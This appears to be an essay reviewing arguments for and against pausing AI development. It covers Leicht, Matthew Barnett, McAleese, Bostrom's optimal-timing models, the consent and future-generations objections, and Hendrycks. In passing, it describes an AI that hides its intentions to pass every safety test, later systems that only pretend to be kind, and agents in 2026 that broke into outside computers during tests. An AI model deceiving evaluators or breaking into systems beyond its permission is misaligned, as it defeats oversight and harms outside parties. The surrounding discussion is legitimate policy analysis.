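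Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, doubts that politicians would wait for such a treaty. He works on international AI policy and wrote soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre bill. The American coalition for a pause includes people worried about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and extinction. Most of these causes have more voters and lobbyists behind them than extinction does, so he expects their supporters to decide the details of any law. Those supporters would have good reason to pass a national pause before an election and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have no influence over them.

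Leicht thinks slowing AI would waste unusually lucky circumstances. AI developers have little unused computing power to exploit, several private companies compete for the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build up independent assessment of AI companies, and then pass narrow laws to address the faults the assessors find.

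He also rejects the idea that an extreme proposal will make moderate ones look reasonable. Moderate Democrats responded to the data-centre bill by attacking it, and he fears that others will now condemn the pause to show that they are not against technology. A serious accident could quickly make this prediction about American politics wrong.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. If the present situation is better than average, a fresh draw will probably be worse. But a one-year pause would leave most of today's companies, chip factories and governments in place, so the situation afterwards would probably resemble the present one. Leicht's assumption fits a pause of several decades better.

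A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that the data-centre bill already restricts chip exports. That partly addresses the fear that politicians would drop the export controls, but not Leicht's further point that other countries already own some chips and could build their own supply chains over time. His argument is strong against a long pause in the United States alone, but much weaker against a short one or against negotiating a treaty first.

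### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worries about the opposite outcome, a pause that works too well. (He is not the Barnett who proposed the Halt.) He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through laws with no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

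His examples of past moratoria include some that ended quickly and others that became lasting bans.

| Moratorium | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Experiments combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists soon resumed them |
| Some genetic screening in the United States, 2013 | Regulators lifted it |
| Research that makes germs more dangerous, 2014 | Officials lifted it |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | A 1963 treaty turned it into a lasting ban |
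| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Bans remain, with no clear end |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month halt became part of a complete phase-out |

Six examples can't show how often moratoria become permanent, and a lasting ban isn't always a mistake. Few people want governments to resume nuclear tests above ground. The German case supports Matthew Barnett's argument best, because Germany gave up a useful technology after what began as a short precaution. He adds that a country can stop a technology without banning it. US law allows new nuclear plants, but US nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

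He expects an AI pause to be especially hard to end. If the law requires companies to prove that their systems are safe, they may not be able to for decades, since an AI that hides its intentions could pass every test. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the hardware overhang becomes, and the more a government will fear the jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. People who want to protect their jobs may also campaign to keep the pause after the original reasons for it are gone.

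To maintain an indefinite pause, governments would have to control technology that keeps getting cheaper. Matthew Barnett estimates that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban raised the price of computing hardware by 1,000 per cent, he thinks a decade of progress could bring it back down. Better training methods would cut the cost further, and researchers often need only modest equipment to find them. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and a police state. Safety researchers would probably learn less from each extra year than from the one before, while people would keep missing out on the wealth and cures that AI might have brought.

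One commenter replied that countries would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting a police state. If so, an indefinite pause is likely to fail rather than lead to tyranny, so it can't give safety researchers unlimited time.

Another commenter said that a moratorium needn't treat all AI alike. If experts found during the moratorium that particular kinds of AI were safe, governments could allow those and keep the ban on the rest. The commenter also thought it foolish not to build a "stop button" just because we might never need it, since it might be impossible to build one later.

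Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Matthew Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023, he saw no strong evidence that it was. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected companies to train later systems to be kind and patient. Someone who thinks later systems might only pretend to be kind will accept a much longer pause.

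### Other catastrophes that AI might have prevented

Humanity faces other threats besides AI, and a friendly superintelligence might protect people from them. A delay would leave people without that protection for longer. McAleese tries to find out whether waiting would increase the risk from those threats more than it would reduce the risk from AI.

He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He also guesses that safety researchers would need about 50 years to bring that risk close to zero, so each year of delay would reduce it by about one percentage point.

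For the other threats, he uses estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and asteroids and other natural threats together about a 1 in 10,000 chance. With natural pandemics and other environmental damage included, these threats add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. A year's delay would therefore reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it would increase the risk from these other threats.

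Future technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, and adds 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two groups of less specific man-made dangers. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his estimate of 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that if these dangers are larger than the danger from AI, or growing, faster AI might reduce the total risk.

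If that 8 per cent were spread evenly over the century, a year's delay would add about 0.08 points, still only about a twelfth of what McAleese thinks safety researchers could remove. But the risk may be uneven, since somebody might invent a terrible weapon during the pause, when a superintelligence could have helped people defend themselves. The one-point reduction is also a guess, and if safety research slows as researchers solve the easier problems, each year of delay will eventually add more risk than it removes. For this reason, McAleese thinks delaying superintelligence for hundreds of years would probably be unwise.

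Some of the pandemic risk comes from AI agents that can run biological design software, so a pause on such agents could reduce that risk as well. McAleese recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A pause on general AI could follow this advice if it still let researchers use narrow programs that detect outbreaks or help develop vaccines.

### What delaying a harmless narrow system would add

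Stopping an American hospital's mammogram-reading program would provide almost none of the benefits expected from a pause. It wouldn't teach anyone how to control a superintelligence or make Chinese diplomats more willing to sign a treaty. In Gan's terms, the program has no state hazard, and improving it isn't a dangerous step. Stopping it could free some computing power for safety research, but a small medical program uses so little that researchers would hardly notice.

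The exception is a case where exempting the program makes the pause on dangerous AI less likely to hold. A company might present a general model as a medical one, or a country might use its exempt chips to break a treaty. One can estimate the harm like this:

risk added by an exemption = increase in the chance that the pause fails × risk reduction if the pause works

Suppose a working pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, as in Gan's best case, and exempting all medical AI made the pause one percentage point more likely to fail. The exemption would then add 0.6 points to the chance of catastrophe, which is a lot if the catastrophe is human extinction. An exemption only for very small training runs should add far less, because a company can't hide a frontier model in a two-day run on four chips. A protein model trained on a thousand chips is a harder case, and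 delaying it might be justified until inspectors can check what it is learning.

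## How are lost benefits weighed against the risk of extinction?

The reader who called the cost of slowing AI trivial compared general AI to an unsafe aeroplane. If engineers thought a plane had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic failure, almost nobody would think it reasonable to board, even to fly home to see family. The reader added that people at least understand how planes work, but not how AI works, so it makes sense to hold AI back until they do.

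The analogy's comparison of sizes is hard to fault. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive means an expected 820 million deaths, and at present that many people die from all causes in almost 14 years. But the analogy fits AI better in some respects than in others.

The plane analogy is too favorable to AI developers in one respect. A passenger chooses whether to board, and the people she leaves at home are safe. If a company launches a dangerous superintelligence, it endangers everybody on Earth, including people who have never heard of the company.

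As the reader said, the passenger has other, slower ways to visit family, such as taking a train. Similarly, ordinary research and narrow AI might deliver some of the cures people want from general AI, or developers might build general AI later and more safely. Patients born after a cure arrives lose nothing from the wait.

But a passenger with a month to live might sensibly accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash if the only hospital that can treat her is at the other end of the flight and she would die before a train got there. The analogy assumes that staying at home is safe, which isn't true for people who are old or very ill. She would also be risking the lives of the other passengers, though, most of whom could wait for a better plane.

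### The break-even risk reduction

Arithmetic can settle part of this. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a given delay. If the catastrophe is extinction, and only people alive today count, then:

break-even risk reduction = deaths caused by the delay ÷ world population

For example, a delay that leads to 82 million deaths prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because 82 million is one per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people.

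| Deaths caused by the delay | Break-even cut in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 0.001 percentage points |
| 10 million, slightly more than a year's cancer deaths | About 0.12 percentage points |
| 60 million, roughly a year's deaths from all causes | About 0.7 percentage points |

Delaying a single narrow system for a year would usually cause far fewer deaths than the first row shows. The last row is an extreme case, in which AI would have prevented every death on Earth for a year. Even then, a year's pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is McAleese's guess. The 12-month pause in Gan's main example cuts the risk by 35 points, almost fifty times the reduction needed to justify those deaths. But both risk reductions are assumptions. If a year of safety research cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, a pause would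 still be worthwhile if it led to 100,000 deaths, but not if it led to 60 million.

Counting deaths gives the death of a five-year-old the same weight as that of a 90-year-old. Counting years of life instead can change the answer. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so extinction would destroy roughly 330 billion years of life. If a delayed treatment would have given 10 million patients ten more years each, the delay loses 100 million years of life, and the break-even figure falls from 0.12 to 0.03 percentage points.

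Both counts leave out the pain and poverty that AI might relieve, which would raise the figure, and everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, which would lower it enormously.

### When a trivial cost is still a waste

Giving up a benefit is a waste if people could have kept it without adding any risk, even if the loss is tiny compared with the deaths of 8.2 billion people. If a hospital's AI that reads mammograms saves ten lives a year, banning it leads to ten deaths a year and makes nobody safer.

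The break-even figure also shows that the reader's worry about abuse of exemptions could be a strong objection. Suppose an exemption for medical AI saved 10,000 lives a year during a ten-year pause, or 100,000 in all, and a successful pause would cut the risk of extinction by 60 percentage points, as in Gan's best case. The exemption would then be worth having only if it raised the pause's chance of failure by less than about 1 in 50,000, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

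But a ban without exemptions could also make a pause fail, because governments would be less willing to join. If that lowered the chance of a successful pause by even 1 in 1,000, the ban would do far more harm than an exemption that raised the chance of failure by 1 in 50,000. Because both numbers are so small, it is more useful to ask whether a particular program could help somebody defeat the pause, and a small program that reads mammograms almost certainly could not.

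### Which people count?

The break-even calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8.2 billion people. An impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation that would exist only if humanity survives, which could include vastly more people than are alive now.

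The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a well-known paper from each point of view. "Astronomical Waste", from 2003, takes the impersonal one. It observes that humanity could eventually fill other star systems with people living good lives, and that every year of delay in developing the technology loses some of those lives. Extinction would lose all of them, while a delay would lose only a tiny share because the future could be so long. If humanity could last a billion years, one per cent of its future is ten million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that it would be worth waiting millions of years to cut existential risk by a single percentage point. On that view, "trivial" is a fair description of almost any delay that people could really cause.

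Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took the person-affecting view and mostly favoured speed. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. About 170,000 people die every day, he writes, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He thinks building superintelligence is more like surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so fairly soon.

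### Why 97 per cent?

Bostrom begins by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes people would live an average of 40 more years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30.

If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if:

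(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent

So a person who wanted only to maximise her expected years of life would accept up to a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies. The threshold is this high almost entirely because the calculation assumes 1,400 years of life with superintelligence. If superintelligence extended her remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

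The 97 per cent threshold also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. The threshold then falls to 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 72 per cent.

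People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. With a typical value for this effect from health economics, and no discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times. The threshold then drops only to 93 per cent, so this effect matters much less than discounting.

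All these thresholds are far above the risk that would keep people off an aeroplane. But they apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and most people who want a pause would like to launch later.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom next supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly as long as:

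risk of failure × share removed per year > yearly death rate × chance of success

Bostrom weighs the risk that a year of research removes against the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have worked. He sets the death rate at one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, because average remaining life expectancy is 40 years.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80 per cent chance of benefiting from AI, so the expected loss is also 2 points. The gain and loss almost balance, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk is 50 per cent, a year's research removes 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so it is worth waiting much longer.

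The table lists the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3 per cent discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
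| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Faster safety research shortens the best wait before launch, because the work is finished sooner. Very slow research can also shorten it, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If research removes only 1 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, the best choice in the first model is to launch immediately. With discounting, the best wait becomes 29 years, so the immediate-launch result is unreliable.

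In these models, launching is still dangerous after the best delay. With all the assumptions in the last row and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is 8.4 years, and launching then has a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is also too high. It implies about 205 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or less than 0.8 per cent of the population. The real rate is lower because many people are young and won't die for decades. The difference hardly matters in a choice between launching now and never launching, but it matters a lot in deciding whether to wait a few years. On the person-affecting view, using a rate of 1 per cent, which allows for today's population growing older, lengthens the best wait at an initial risk of 20 per cent from eight months to about eight and a half years,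 and the risk at launch falls to 8 per cent.

The best length of wait also varies from person to person. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year has good reason to want an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so in the basic model she loses almost nothing by waiting until the risk is tiny. Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable. He thinks a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would also choose an earlier date.

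One commenter feared that following the model would mean postponing the launch forever. A three-year wait might be optimal this year, and another three-year wait might be optimal next year, when a new set of people is alive. This doesn't happen in the basic model, where the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of research lowers the risk toward that level. Bostrom acknowledges that real decision-makers could still keep postponing, but the cause would be their own reluctance or a change in who was deciding.

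### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore recommends an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers move quickly until they can build AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

In his main examples, research on the finished system reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then by 25 per cent over the following year. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year and eventually to 2 per cent. The first 16 months cut the risk by almost half. In the example where progress slows to 5 per cent, a 16-month pause is best if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent. If AGI would normally take five more years to build and developers could skip those years, the best choice in the model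 would be to skip them and then pause for 16 months.

Bostrom's argument conflicts with Gan's case for pausing early. Gan assumes that a laboratory keeps running its new systems during a pause, whereas in Bostrom's main model a finished AGI does nothing until somebody launches it. The events of 2026 support Gan on this point, since the agents that broke into outside computers did so during tests. Bostrom does consider that systems close to AGI may make the world more dangerous, but he takes this as a reason to keep the pause short.

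He prefers something like a surgical pause, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government moratoria. He fears, much as Miles does, that badly designed rules would slow useful applications and do nothing about the real risks. He also fears that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military.

Narrow AI could change Bostrom's calculation. He writes that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, it could make sense to delay AGI much longer, because most people alive today would survive the wait. The table shows the best length of pause in his model once AGI is available, first with today's death rate and then with everyone already at the low death rate of a 20-year-old.

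| | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's death rate, 3 per cent discount | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Low death rate, 3 per cent discount | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Low death rate, 1.5 per cent discount | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

People who want a long pause on general AI therefore have a reason to protect narrow medical AI. The more it can help people who are old or ill, the less those people lose during a pause. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though they would greatly change his answer. Bostrom gave no estimate in his reply, but said that progress on ageing has been slow so far and that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

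### Would people agree to the operation?

Surgeons need their patients' consent, and critics quickly asked who had consented to launching superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks that no one should launch it without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, but he calls the silence about consent in Bostrom's paper shockingly elitist. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent, because that would amount to a ban.

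Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of the paper, also objected that the calculation leaves out a patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but may still want someone to analyse the options first. Similarly, he said, people can study how different launch dates would affect them without settling who should choose the date. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a developer acting on the result, because that developer would be choosing for everyone.

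Kulveit and Haggstrom both doubt that the model measures what people want. Many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, regardless of how long they themselves live. Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people would think it crazy to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20 or 95 per cent. Bostrom replied that a wish to protect one's children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

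Other commenters questioned whether everyone would get the treatment, and one suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might. Average life expectancy would then rise by around four hours, and the acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the acceptable risk 77 per cent. The other nine-tenths would run the same risk without benefiting, so the average doesn't show whether the gamble is good for each person.

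The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everybody else in servitude forever. Another replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to do this, because machines would do all the work better, though that wouldn't stop someone who enjoyed domination. If such an outcome were as bad as a successful launch is good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel out one percentage point of the probability of success.

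### People who are not alive yet

The most heated argument was about the person-affecting view itself. LessWrong user habryka said that, under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality. He compared the paper's assumptions to those of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He also thought politicians would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could live happily until death.

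Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more complicated view of ethics, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He said he doesn't regard it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations in debt. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about their own, but thought this was very different from not caring whether future generations exist at all. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad.

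In the model, the best wait before launch is much longer if people give even a little weight to future generations. One reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk and research that removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the chance of extinction at launch falls from about 19 to 6 per cent.

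Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter who noticed this thought almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible. The gamble with everyone's lives is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

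Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure is only about when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave some people with everything and others with nothing. These are good reasons to distinguish the lottery from launching AI. But under his more cautious models, launching can still be the best choice at a risk of about 20 per cent, and most people would probably also refuse to kill one person in five for the benefit of the other four.

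Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him publish a case for hurrying, then answer any critic by saying he only wanted to see where the person-affecting view leads. Bostrom does say in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But Kulveit expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway, and readers can easily miss how much depends on its assumptions. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, passed on the abstract, which includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance", but many people won't know that this leaves out everybody who might be born later.

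Some people favour acceleration for the sake of those now alive. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects AI to bring billions of people faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He says people almost never ask him to consider the next few billion years when they debate other decisions. A commenter who agreed with Bostrom's approach wrote that if more than 10²³ future people count fully, the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing by comparison. The commenter found that ghastly, but admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

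This commenter also said that a pause would harm the sick. Someone else answered that going without a delayed cure is different from being harmed. A cancer patient can sue the factory that poisoned her but not a scientist who retired a year short of finding the cure. The commenter replied that a government which forbids research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. That is a better comparison for a legal ban, but it assumes that the surgery endangers only the patient. Stopping the surgeon could be right if the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital.

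### Making the risk negligible first

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors don't think large benefits can justify a substantial risk of extinction. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, they argued that developers should proceed slowly and carefully enough to make the risk negligible first, since extinction would be permanent. Similarly, airline passengers don't weigh each holiday against the chance of a crash, because they expect regulators to ground any plane that isn't extremely safe.

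How long this rule delays launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose "negligible" means a chance of 1 in 100,000, and the risk starts at 20 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, developers could launch after about 14 years. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth each year, they would have to wait 94 years, and nearly everyone alive today would die first. Someone with an impersonal view should accept either wait without much hesitation. On the person-affecting view, waiting 14 years may be reasonable, but waiting 94 years means giving up superintelligence altogether.

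The rule requires no wait for most narrow systems, because their chance of causing extinction is already negligible. But developers of a powerful biological design model might have to wait until they could show that nobody would use it to make a pathogen capable of killing everyone.
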